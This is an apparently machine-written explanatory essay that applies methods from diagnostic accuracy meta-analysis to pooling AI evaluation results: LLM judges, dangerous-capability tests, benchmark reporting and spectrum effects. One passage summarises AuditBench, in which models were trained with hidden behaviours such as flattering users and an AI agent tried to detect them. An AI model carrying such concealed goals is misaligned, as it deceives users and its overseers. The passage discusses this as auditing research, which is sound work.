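# What diagnostic accuracy meta-analysis teaches about aggregating AI evaluation evidence

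## Accuracy studies in medicine and evaluations of AI

Diagnostic test accuracy research measures how well a medical test separates people who have a condition from people who do not. Single studies are often small, and even a large one may contain few people with the condition, so since the late 1980s researchers have used meta-analysis to pool results from separate studies statistically. People who evaluate AI systems now also need to work out what separate results show together, because several teams may test the same model or safety filter on different cases and with different graders.

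Medicine has standard terms for the parts of an accuracy study. The *index test* is the test being evaluated, the *target condition* is what it should detect, and the *reference standard* is the procedure whose results researchers treat as the truth. In a hospital, these might be a blood test, a fungal infection and an agreed list of clinical criteria. In an AI laboratory, they might be an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades another model's outputs), an unsafe output and the labels of human experts.

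### The two-by-two table

An accuracy study applies both the index test and the reference standard to its cases and sorts them into four cells. In a hypothetical example, experts label 500 chatbot outputs and find 100 of them unsafe, and an LLM judge grades the same 500.

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
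| Judge clears | 20 (false negatives) | 360 (true negatives) | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* (Takwoingi, Riley and Deeks, 2015) gives the standard definitions. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the target condition that test positive, here 80/100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that test negative, here 360/400, or 90%.

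The *predictive values* are calculated along the rows. Of the 120 outputs the judge flagged, 80 were unsafe, a positive predictive value of 67%. Of the 380 it cleared, 360 were safe, a negative predictive value of 95%. Both figures depend on *prevalence*, the share of all cases that have the condition (20% here), so values measured in one setting often do not apply in another.

*Likelihood ratios* show how much a result should shift belief. The positive ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, 0.80/0.10 = 8. The negative ratio is the false-negative rate divided by specificity, 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.22. Before the judge grades an output, the odds that it is unsafe are 100 to 400, or 0.25. A flag multiplies these odds by 8, giving 2 to 1, the same 67% probability as before. A clearance multiplies them by 0.22, giving about 0.056, or a 5% probability that the output is unsafe.

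The *diagnostic odds ratio* summarizes a test's accuracy in one number. It is the product of the correct cells divided by the product of the wrong ones, here (80 × 360)/(40 × 20) = 36, and it equals the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. Takwoingi and colleagues find it useful for comparing tests overall but unhelpful in the clinic, because it doesn't show which kind of error a test makes. A second judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would also score 36. On the same 500 outputs, it would miss 10 unsafe ones instead of 20 and wrongly flag 80 safe ones instead of 40. It would suit a developer who screens for bioweapon recipes better than one who runs a homework helper.

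### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most tests produce a score or a graded impression, so someone has to choose a cut-off for a positive result, called the *threshold*. If higher scores indicate the condition, raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

The galactomannan test is a blood test for a dangerous fungal infection in people with weakened immune systems. *Galactomannan detection for invasive aspergillosis in immunocompromized patients* (Leeflang, Debets-Ossenkopp and colleagues, 2008) pooled studies of the test separately for three cut-offs. Sensitivity was 78% and specificity 81% at a cut-off of 0.5, 75% and 91% at 1.0, and 64% and 95% at 1.5. Among 100 patients, 8 of whom have the infection, the lowest cut-off would miss 2 infections and lead to 17 people being treated or referred unnecessarily, while the highest would miss 3 and lead to 5. The reviewers urge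 caution with these numbers because results varied so much between studies. The estimates for the three cut-offs also come from different sets of studies (seven, twelve and seventeen), so the differences between them are not purely due to the cut-off.

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each threshold gives one point, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal. A good test's curve bends close to the upper left corner, while random guessing gives the diagonal. The area under the curve is another single-number summary. Like the diagnostic odds ratio, it can be the same for two tests that make quite different errors at the threshold people use.

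AI developers make the same trade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "wider safety margin" for the classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests to Fable. Anthropic accepts that they will also block some benign uses.

Thresholds can also be implicit. A radiologist reading a scan applies one without writing down a number, and so does an LLM judge whose instructions define "harmful" in prose. Two teams that give the same judge differently worded instructions are probably using different thresholds, even if both report a "harmful response rate".

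### How pooling began

According to *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* (Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues, 2013), the first meta-analyses of test accuracy largely copied the methods for pooling treatment trials. These methods were a poor fit because they were designed for one result per study. An accuracy study has two, sensitivity and specificity, which move in opposite directions as the threshold for a positive test changes. Moses, Littenberg and colleagues then published a regression that accounted for thresholds and that ordinary researchers could run.

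Their method works with log odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). For each study it forms two quantities:

D = logit(sensitivity) − logit(false-positive rate)

S = logit(sensitivity) + logit(false-positive rate)

D is the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio and measures accuracy. S rises as the test flags more cases both with and without the condition, so it serves as a proxy for the threshold. The analyst fits a straight line, D = a + bS, and converts it back into a summary ROC curve. The two invented judges above both have D = ln 36, about 3.58, but S is −0.81 for the stricter judge and +0.81 for the more lenient one. The regression would therefore treat them as equally accurate tests at different thresholds, which is a fair interpretation of the data.

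The regression assumes that studies differ only through threshold and chance, but real studies also differ in patients, settings and the skill of whoever runs the test. Takwoingi and colleagues now recommend it for preliminary analysis only. Two hierarchical models, the bivariate model and the hierarchical summary ROC (HSROC) model, replace it. Both separate the sampling error within each study from true variation between studies.

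Setting up institutions to publish these reviews took longer than working out the mathematics. Cochrane, the international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, registered a methods group for diagnostic tests in 1996 but decided that year that it was not ready to publish such reviews. It reconsidered in 2003. At a meeting in Freiburg the following year, some participants proposed a database of likelihood ratios and pre-test probabilities for doctors to combine at the bedside, but the group chose sensitivity and specificity instead. The first Cochrane review of test accuracy, the galactomannan review by Leeflang and colleagues, appeared in October 2008.

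Most of the delay arose because each study reports a pair of measures, sensitivity and specificity, and both depend on the threshold. Suppose one study runs a judge strictly and finds 50% sensitivity and 97.3% specificity, while another runs it leniently and finds the reverse. Each has a diagnostic odds ratio of 36. Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately gives 73.6% for both, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 8 and makes the judge look much worse than it was in either study.

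Study design adds a difficulty that statistics cannot fix. Reviewers who pool treatment studies can look for randomised trials and trust them most. In their history of the Cochrane reviews, Leeflang and colleagues note that test accuracy research has no comparable "best" design, or even standard names for its designs, which makes the studies hard to find and rank. A test's accuracy also varies with the population, the setting and the definition of the condition, so reviewers should expect results to differ between studies. AI evaluation has the same problems, and the "test" may also be several different things.

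### Three ways to read an AI evaluation

An LLM judge or a safety classifier is the closest match to a medical test. The cases are single outputs, human labels serve as the reference standard, and the two-by-two table applies as it stands. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set the problem up in exactly these terms, with a "correct" answer as the target condition. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the share that the judge marks correct will on average be

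p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

This equals θ for every θ only if the judge is perfect. A judge that accepts every answer produces a score of 100% regardless of the model's true accuracy. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. In the chatbot example, where the condition is "unsafe", the same formula gives 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24, so the judge flags 24% of outputs although only 20% are unsafe. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this error in medical screening tests in 1978. The correction depends on trusting the human labels, and Lee and colleagues assume that the humans agree or have a rule for settling disputes.

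A whole evaluation can also serve as the index test. Each case is then a model, and the target condition is a property of that model, such as a dangerous capability or a hidden goal. Sensitivity is the share of models with that property that the evaluation detects. A regulator would most like to know this kind of accuracy, but it is much harder to measure.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model in theory how well tests detect dangerous capabilities. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, give a set of tests a detection rate at each level, and take the highest level detected as the estimate of how dangerous the model is. With a constant detection rate r, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a danger threshold by a distance g is 1 − exp(−r × g). If r is 2 and g is 0.5, that chance is 63%, so more than a third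 of such models would go unnoticed. Bova and colleagues also assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, which is equivalent to setting specificity to 100% in a two-by-two table. Their estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. Real evaluations can also overestimate danger, for instance when the test questions were in a model's training data.

An experiment needs models whose true condition is known, and researchers can build them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and then set an AI agent to find them. The agent named the right behaviour in about a third of its runs with ordinary chat access and in more than half with the best added tool. Few evaluations can offer a detection rate like this, measured against a known truth. But all 56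 models had a hidden behaviour, so the main results give no estimate of specificity. The set-up could not easily have produced one, because the agent always had to finish with a list of ten guesses and could not report finding nothing. An LLM classifier then decided whether any guess matched, so the test of whole models depends on a test of single outputs that has its own errors.

Actual release decisions are even less clear-cut. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones. In a test of running influence campaigns, a variant without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as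 inconclusive because the test looked saturated and used simulated people as targets. A two-by-two table has no cell for inconclusive results, and an analyst who drops them without reporting it will usually make the test look more accurate than it is.

Sample size also matters for negative findings. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask how many trials it takes to show that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than a set rate. They find that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. More trials would solve that problem, but they wouldn't make up for a weak *scaffold* (the prompts, tools and control software around a model), which can hold the success rate near zero however often evaluators repeat the test.

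A benchmark score is a third kind of measure, a single proportion such as the 74% of questions a model answers correctly. It has no sensitivity or specificity of its own, because it doesn't classify models as having or lacking a condition and there is no reference standard to check it against. The closest medical equivalent is a prevalence survey, which estimates how common a disease is, sometimes with an imperfect test. When an LLM judge grades the answers, the score combines the model's behaviour with the judge's errors according to the formula above. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) extends this point to win rates, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The raw win rate estimates the judge's preferences, not people's.

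To turn a score into a test, someone has to fix a cut-off (such as "above 60% counts as capable") and compare the resulting classifications with independent evidence about the same models. Until then, the medical methods divide roughly as follows.

| Method | Judge or classifier of single outputs | Whole evaluation of a model | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Yes, against human labels | Only with models of known status, both with and without the property | No |
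| ROC curve | Yes, if the strictness can vary | In principle, over many known models | No |
| Correction for grader error | Yes | Yes, for any judge used inside it | Yes, if a judge graded it |
| Joint pooling of paired measures | Yes | Not until enough studies report both measures | No; pool one proportion instead |
| Checks on bias and applicability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What published benchmarks report

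Most published AI results belong in the last column. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) used the proportion of binary outcomes, such as safe or unsafe, or attack succeeded or failed, as their main or only measure. The benchmarks typically gave this proportion without a confidence interval, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of harm. Reporting a binary proportion is legitimate, and medicine routinely pools such figures, but the proportion needs a margin of error and some description of the grader.

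The margin of error is usually missing from capability benchmarks too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission matters most for small benchmarks. If one model scores 80% and another 75% on separate samples of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +17 percentage points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them item by item would usually narrow the interval, but most of these papers did not report that calculation either.

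The review by Bean and colleagues contains a small accuracy study. The team used a language model as a screening test to cut 2,189 candidate papers to 522, checked it against human labels on 50 papers, and reported an F1 score of 84%. F1 is another single-number summary. It combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and a score of 84% is compatible with any sensitivity from about 72% to 100%. The screen may therefore have missed anywhere from almost none to more than a quarter of the eligible papers. The manual check that followed could not recover them because it covered only the 522 papers that passed the screen.

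## Stating the question and collecting the results

Before a review team screens any papers, it has to settle which question the papers should answer. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), which revises a widely used tool for judging accuracy studies, includes this step in a six-phase procedure. In the first four phases, reviewers state the question, describe an ideal trial that would answer it, draw a flow diagram of each study and list the estimates of accuracy they will assess. They then judge risk of bias and applicability, with the help of signalling questions, and reach an overall judgement.

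### The synthesis question

A question about test accuracy names the participants, the index test and the target condition. The usual format for treatment reviews also names a comparator. *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* (Salameh, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2020) explains that accuracy questions omit it because "comparator" could mean a rival test, current practice or the reference standard.

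Their checklist, PRISMA-DTA, also has reviewers state what the test is for and, if possible, how accurate it must be. One of their examples is a review of a CT scan that picks out kidney stones treatable with drugs. The reviewers required a specificity of at least 95%, because a false positive would put a patient on a treatment that was bound to fail. They set no minimum sensitivity, since patients whose stones the scan missed would get the standard treatment.

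Studies can answer the question "How accurately does an LLM judge detect unsafe actions in agent transcripts from ordinary use?" (A transcript is the record of an agent's messages, commands and their results.) "Are LLM judges good at safety?" is too vague because it specifies neither the cases nor the condition. The words "from ordinary use" matter because many published tests use staged attacks instead. The question should also state the judge's role, since more false alarms are acceptable when a judge picks out transcripts for human reviewers than when it shuts an agent down.

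### An ideal trial for an LLM judge

Reviewers compare real studies against the ideal trial, so it doesn't have to be affordable. According to the QUADAS team at the University of Bristol, it helps them assess applicability and focus their judgements about bias. For the question above, it might look like this.

| Part | Ideal trial |
|---|---|
| Objective | Estimate the sensitivity and specificity of one judge that selects transcripts for human review. The minimum is 90% sensitivity with no more than 2% false positives. |
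| Cases | A random sample of all transcripts from one deployed agent over three months, including long and broken ones. Nobody adds staged attacks or known incidents. |
| Index test | One model version, prompt and threshold, all fixed before sampling. The judge sees only what it would see in real use, and has no access to the human labels. |
| Target condition | At least one action that destroys data, exposes private information or exceeds what the user authorised. Two experts independently check every transcript against the system logs without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. |
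| Analysis | One transcript per user. Every sampled transcript enters the two-by-two table. If the judge returns no usable verdict, the transcript counts as flagged, because a person would have to read it. |

If 1 transcript in 100 is unsafe, experts in the ideal study have to read about 10,000 to find 100 unsafe ones. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 94%. Real studies will therefore fall short of the ideal, and writing it down lets reviewers identify where. For example, a study of scripted attacks departs from it in the cases, and a study that uses a second LLM to supply the "true" labels departs from it in the target condition.

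### Flow diagrams and single estimates

In phase 3, reviewers draw a flow diagram of the cases in each real study. Suppose a team collects 1,000 transcripts. The judge can't process 120 because they are too long, and it returns an unreadable verdict on another 30. Experts then label 600 of the remaining 850. The abstract may report only "88% sensitivity on 600 transcripts", but the diagram shows that 400 are missing and at which step they dropped out. It should also show how the team chose the 600, because a choice that depended on the judge's verdicts could cause verification bias.

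Phase 4 is a list of estimates, which reflects one of the main changes in the new version. Reviewers who used the previous tool, QUADAS-2, judged each study as a whole. According to Salameh and colleagues, its guidance was to rate the entire study at high risk of bias if any one domain was at high risk. But a single paper can contain both good and bad estimates. Researchers might test a judge at a threshold they fixed in advance, then at whichever threshold worked best on the same transcripts. The second estimate will usually be too high. If reviewers gave the whole paper one rating, they would either mark down the first estimate unfairly or overlook the bias in the second.

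The list can get long, since two judges, three thresholds and two sets of human labels make twelve estimates. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* offers a sensible rule for choosing one for a summary, which reviewers write down beforehand. They first discard the estimates that don't bear on their question. If several remain, they choose by the study's stated primary endpoint and prespecified test set. Without such a rule, reviewers can pick the number they like best, just as the original authors could.

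*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* is an early review that used the new tool, and it covers a tissue stain for a cancer mutation. The review assessed 28 estimates separately and rated 20 at high risk of bias for the choice of participants but only 11 for the analysis.

### Recovering the two-by-two table

Each estimate on the list needs its four cells, and many authors don't print them. Taylor, in *Tip for data extraction in meta-analysis*, shows how to rebuild them from summary figures. With sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and the total number of cases:

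true positives = sensitivity × prevalence × total

false negatives = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence × total

true negatives = specificity × (1 − prevalence) × total

false positives = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × total

Taylor's example is a blood test for heart failure in 205 people, with 34% prevalence, 97% sensitivity and 44% specificity. The formulas give 67.6 true positives, 2.1 false negatives, 59.5 true negatives and 75.8 false positives. Rounding each cell separately gives a total of 206. It is safer to round the groups first, to 70 people with heart failure and 135 without. The cells are then 68, 2, 59 and 76, which add up to 205.

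Four unknown cells need four independent numbers. Taylor lists other sets that work, such as the total, the prevalence and both predictive values.

AI papers often give only accuracy, the share of cases on which the judge and the experts agree. In the earlier example of 500 chatbot outputs, 100 of them unsafe, the judge was right on 440, or 88%. Those figures alone fit any sensitivity from 40% to 100%, and any specificity from 85% to 100%. One more number, the count of flagged outputs, settles it:

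true positives = (flagged + unsafe + correct − total)/2 = (120 + 100 + 440 − 500)/2 = 80

Some authors also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *A* is the raw agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*)

*E* depends on how often the judge and the experts each say "unsafe", so a reader who knows kappa, *A* and the experts' rate can solve for the judge's rate. Here kappa is 0.65, and because of rounding, the number of true positives could be anything from 78 to 81, which is close enough for most purposes. If a paper doesn't report even the share of unsafe cases, the reviewer has to write to its authors. Salameh and colleagues want reviews to report which figures were obtained this way and which were imputed.

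### Steps, transcripts, tasks and scenarios

This arithmetic doesn't help if two papers count different things. On a medical scan, for example, a radiologist may find one tumour in a patient and miss another, so PRISMA-DTA has reviewers state whether they count patients or lesions.

Agent evaluations have at least four possible units: steps, transcripts, tasks and scenarios. Suppose a study has 4 scenarios with 5 tasks each. The agent attempts each task 5 times and takes 50 steps per attempt, which makes 100 transcripts and 5,000 steps. The judge reads every step. A transcript, task or scenario counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and as flagged if the judge flags any step in it.

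| Unit | Cases | Unsafe | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 5,000 | 60 | 30/60 = 50% | 4,891/4,940 = 99% |
| Transcript | 100 | 20 | 16/20 = 80% | 48/80 = 60% |
| Task | 20 | 8 | 8/8 = 100% | 1/12 = 8% |
| Scenario | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 100% | No safe scenarios |

The judge is the same in every row, but its specificity drops sharply because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1% per step, a safe 50-step transcript has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Part of the rise in sensitivity is spurious, because a judge that misses the unsafe step but flags a harmless one in the same transcript still gets credit for a detection.

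The unit of analysis also affects the margin of error. Five attempts at one task resemble each other, so 100 transcripts from 20 tasks carry less information than 100 unrelated ones. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 100 transcripts carry about as much information as 33 unrelated ones. A reviewer should pick the unit that matches the decision, such as the transcript when the decision is about human review of transcripts, and convert results from the other studies to that unit where the data allow.

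### Searching for results

Several of the 27 items on the PRISMA-DTA checklist concern the search. Reviewers give the full search strategy for every database so others can repeat it. They report how many studies they excluded at each stage and why, and include a two-by-two table for every analysis they use.

AI results are harder to search for, because they appear in preprints, developers' system cards, leaderboards and code repositories as well as journals. Leaderboards also change, so a reviewer needs to save a dated copy. *Frontier Lag* (Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 18.4% of the papers available in full text stated when the evaluation took place, and that the median paper tested models well behind the best one available at the time. A review that pools such papers to show "what LLMs can do" will understate what current models can do, even if every number in it is correct.

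Central repositories make evaluation results easier to collect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a reporting layer to a community repository, but warns that the repository is incomplete and that the missing results probably differ from those it holds. It also warns that developers may present a high score for complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation.

Language model pipelines can now find relevant papers, extract the scores and details such as the prompting method, and compile them in a dataset that grows as new papers appear. This makes large reviews feasible, but extraction errors add up across fields. If a model gets each field right 97% of the time and a record has six fields, only about 83% of records will be fully correct, assuming the errors are independent. The worst errors are likely to be in fields such as the threshold or the unit of analysis, which authors often leave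 implicit.

Medical reviewers already have a routine for checking extracted data. In *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues, 2014), one person extracted the data and a second checked a random third of the reviews. The team had decided to stop there if fewer than 3% of the entries differed, and the two people agreed on 98.6%. The same check would suit data extracted by a language model, though no extraction method can recover unpublished results.

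### Missing studies and Deeks' test

Reviewers of treatment trials can compare published trials with public registries, where researchers register trials before they start. Accuracy studies have no registry with comparable coverage. The main registration rules cover studies that assign people to a treatment, and many accuracy studies don't assign anyone because they use stored samples or old records. Salameh and colleagues encourage researchers to register planned accuracy studies, but a reviewer usually can't tell how many studies were started and never published.

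The motive for leaving an accuracy study unpublished is also less clear than for a treatment trial. A trial "fails" when its result isn't statistically significant, but most accuracy studies test no hypothesis, and what counts as disappointing accuracy depends on how the test will be used. There is little direct evidence on publication bias. Van Enst and colleagues cite a comparison of registered accuracy studies with later publications. It found that non-publication and selective publication were common, but it included too few studies for firm conclusions. Another team followed conference abstracts and found no sign of publication bias.

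Reviewers can look for indirect signs of missing studies with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its size or precision. Results from small studies vary more by chance, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. A gap on one side suggests that some small studies are missing.

Egger's test, the usual test of funnel plot symmetry, relates each result to its standard error. Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005), in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, showed that this is misleading for accuracy studies. The squared standard error of the log diagnostic odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the four cells in the two-by-two table, so it depends on the threshold and the accuracy as well as the sample size. A very accurate test produces few false positives and false negatives, and these small counts inflate the standard error and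 make the funnel plot asymmetric even when no study is missing. In one simulation of a highly accurate test, with 5% of participants diseased, Egger's test gave a false alarm 33.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Deeks and colleagues separated out the part of the formula that depends only on sample size, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases without and with the condition. From this they defined an effective sample size:

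ESS = 4n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

The analyst then fits the line

ln(DOR) = a + b/√ESS

where DOR is the diagnostic odds ratio, gives each study a weight equal to its ESS, and tests whether b differs from zero. The 500 chatbot outputs have an ESS of 320. With only 25 unsafe outputs it would be 95, because rare cases limit the precision. If a = 3 and b = 5, the line predicts an odds ratio of 26 for a study with an ESS of 400 and 55 for one with an ESS of 25. A slope like that would suggest that small studies with poor results are missing.

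On 14 studies of ultrasound for blood clots, Egger's test detected strong asymmetry (P = 0.006) and the newer Deeks' test detected none (P = 0.89). Deeks' test loses power quickly when true accuracy varies between studies, as it nearly always does. In the published reviews that van Enst and colleagues examined, it had detected asymmetry in 1 of 15 analyses, so a negative result is weak evidence against publication bias. Partly for this reason, PRISMA-DTA drops the two items on publication bias from the original PRISMA checklist.

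Asymmetry can also have causes other than publication bias. Deeks and colleagues point out that large accuracy studies may be worse than small ones if researchers use existing databases instead of recruiting patients carefully. Huge AI test sets with cheap labels may have the same problem.

They also simulated removing half of all studies, with high-sensitivity studies more likely to be kept. The pooled odds ratio rose only from 37 to 44, but average sensitivity rose from 87% to 94% and specificity fell from 86% to 75%, so a reviewer who looked only at the odds ratio would have noticed little change.

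The test can't be used on most AI results. A benchmark score has no diagnostic odds ratio, and everyone who runs the same benchmark uses the same number of questions, so there is no variation in sample size to plot. The test can be used on studies that compare LLM judges with human labels, but a reviewer would need a good number of them with fairly similar accuracy.

### Selective reporting in AI

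AI developers have a much clearer motive to report results selectively than most researchers who study diagnostic accuracy, because high scores help sell their products. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that providers often publish their own evaluations selectively and that outside researchers have sometimes found lower scores than the developers reported.

The best evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the operators let a few providers test several variants in private and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead at which voters prefer the model about 64% of the time. The researchers also entered their own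 variants and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, so a developer can report a better result by testing several identical models and choosing the best score. Suppose ten variants all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests each on its own random sample of 200 questions. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and the best of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the developer can expect to report about 75%. If all ten answered the same questions, their errors would be correlated and the gain would be smaller.

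Outsiders can rarely see whether a provider tested several variants and published only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) checks whether such hidden selection could explain a published lead, under a stated model of how a provider picks its best variant. A lead that fails the check is "not margin-certified", which does not imply that the provider used hidden selection. For a reviewer, this check is probably more useful than a funnel plot because it works on a single claim.

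Other cases came out through the people involved. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A reviewer who combined those scores would be treating different models as one. The same paper reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, kept the partnership secret until it announced its o3 model, and made only a verbal agreement not to train on the questions.

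### Pre-registration and item-level data

Pre-registration would address the missing results. Before a run, a developer would record the model version, the scaffold, the judge, the threshold, the number of attempts and the main estimate. Readers could then count how many registered runs never led to a published score, and check whether the headline figure was the planned estimate. A developer could still try twenty variants in private and register only the best one, so the log is best kept by whoever controls the test questions, such as a leaderboard operator. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) lists similar fixes, including a ban on withdrawing scores after submission and a public limit on private variants per provider.

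Item-level data would fix many of the remaining problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should release the test conditions and each question, response and score, and they have started a repository, OpenEval, for this purpose. With such data, a reviewer could rebuild the two-by-two table without algebra, switch from steps to transcripts, compare two models question by question, or regrade the answers with a better judge. Jiang and colleagues also use item-level data to find faulty questions. If otherwise strong models do worse than weak ones on a question, its answer key may be wrong. An average score hides such questions and can't show whether a rise came from real progress or leaked test data.

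Published questions can end up in training data and spoil the benchmark, and transcripts from ordinary use contain private information. Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by publishing each item's identifier, task, expert label and judge's score, while withholding the text or sharing it under contract. That would be enough for every calculation in the table of units above, though outsiders couldn't regrade the answers.

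## How the choice of test cases changes measured accuracy

Item-level data let a reviewer rebuild a two-by-two table exactly, but the table describes only the cases chosen for the test set. If an LLM judge catches 98% of blatant violations of a content policy and 60% of borderline ones, its overall sensitivity depends on the proportion of each in the test set.

| Violations | Judge catches | Share in the test set | Share in use |
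|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 98% | 90% | 30% |
| Borderline | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Overall sensitivity | | 94% | 71% |

The judge catches 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942 of violations on the test set and 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.714 in use. Out of 1,000 violations in use, the developer would expect the judge to miss 58, but it would miss 286. The judge is the same in both settings and the labels are perfect, so the difference comes only from the mix of cases. More test cases with the same mix would only narrow the interval around 94%.

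Specificity depends on the mix of safe cases in the same way. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of innocuous outputs and 20% of safe outputs on sensitive topics, such as drug doses, its specificity is 96% when 10% of safe outputs are on sensitive topics and 91% when 40% are.

### Where the idea comes from

Medical researchers call this mix of easy and hard cases the *spectrum*. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study with too narrow a range of patients can make a test look more accurate than it is. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Early optimism about both tests had turned to disappointment. They thought that studying a broader range of patients, and diagnosing them independently of the test, might have prevented this.

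*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why measured accuracy depends on which cases are tested. Most diseases lie on a continuum, and most tests have some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people close to the diagnostic cut-off. In one simulation, where the whole population follows a single bell curve and 20% have the disease, the test has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When the sick and the healthy form two separate groups with few people in between, sensitivity is 98% and specificity is 99% at the same prevalence. Policy violations also lie on a continuum, so a test set without borderline cases will overstate the accuracy of almost any judge.

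Newman and Kohn's textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (2020) notes that sensitivity can also come out too low, if the diseased group contains too many mild cases. An AI red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can produce the same effect by keeping only the attacks that beat an earlier filter. A classifier's sensitivity on those attacks will probably understate how well it catches ordinary misuse.

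### Bias or true difference

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance really varies between groups of people. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* makes the more basic point that the usual definition of sensitivity is incomplete because it doesn't specify a population. On this view, the judge's 94% and 71% are both correct, and the judge has no single sensitivity.

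According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, some authors called test accuracy "unpredictable" because it may depend on too many factors. One proposal was to report the probability of disease after a test result instead, but that wouldn't avoid the problem, since this probability depends on prevalence as well as on the spectrum.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. The 94% is correct for the test set and wrong only when used as an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. A reviewer would call that a problem of applicability. If the researchers set out to study ordinary use and then dropped the hard cases, the estimate is wrong for the study's own question, and a reviewer would call that bias.

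### Single-gate and case-control designs

How a study enrols patients largely determines its spectrum. *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*, a review of how England's health guidance body describes studies, quotes the standard distinction. In a *single-gate* study, all patients enter under one set of criteria, typically their symptoms, before anyone knows who has the disease. A *two-gate* or *case-control* study uses one set of criteria for people with the disease and another for people without it.

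Case-control studies tend to pick clear cases, which inflates sensitivity, and clear non-cases, which inflates specificity. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, call these groups the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". One of their examples is a blood test for acute heart failure in breathless emergency patients. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart and were breathless for some other reason. Specificity was 76% with these 72 patients included and would have been about 82% without them.

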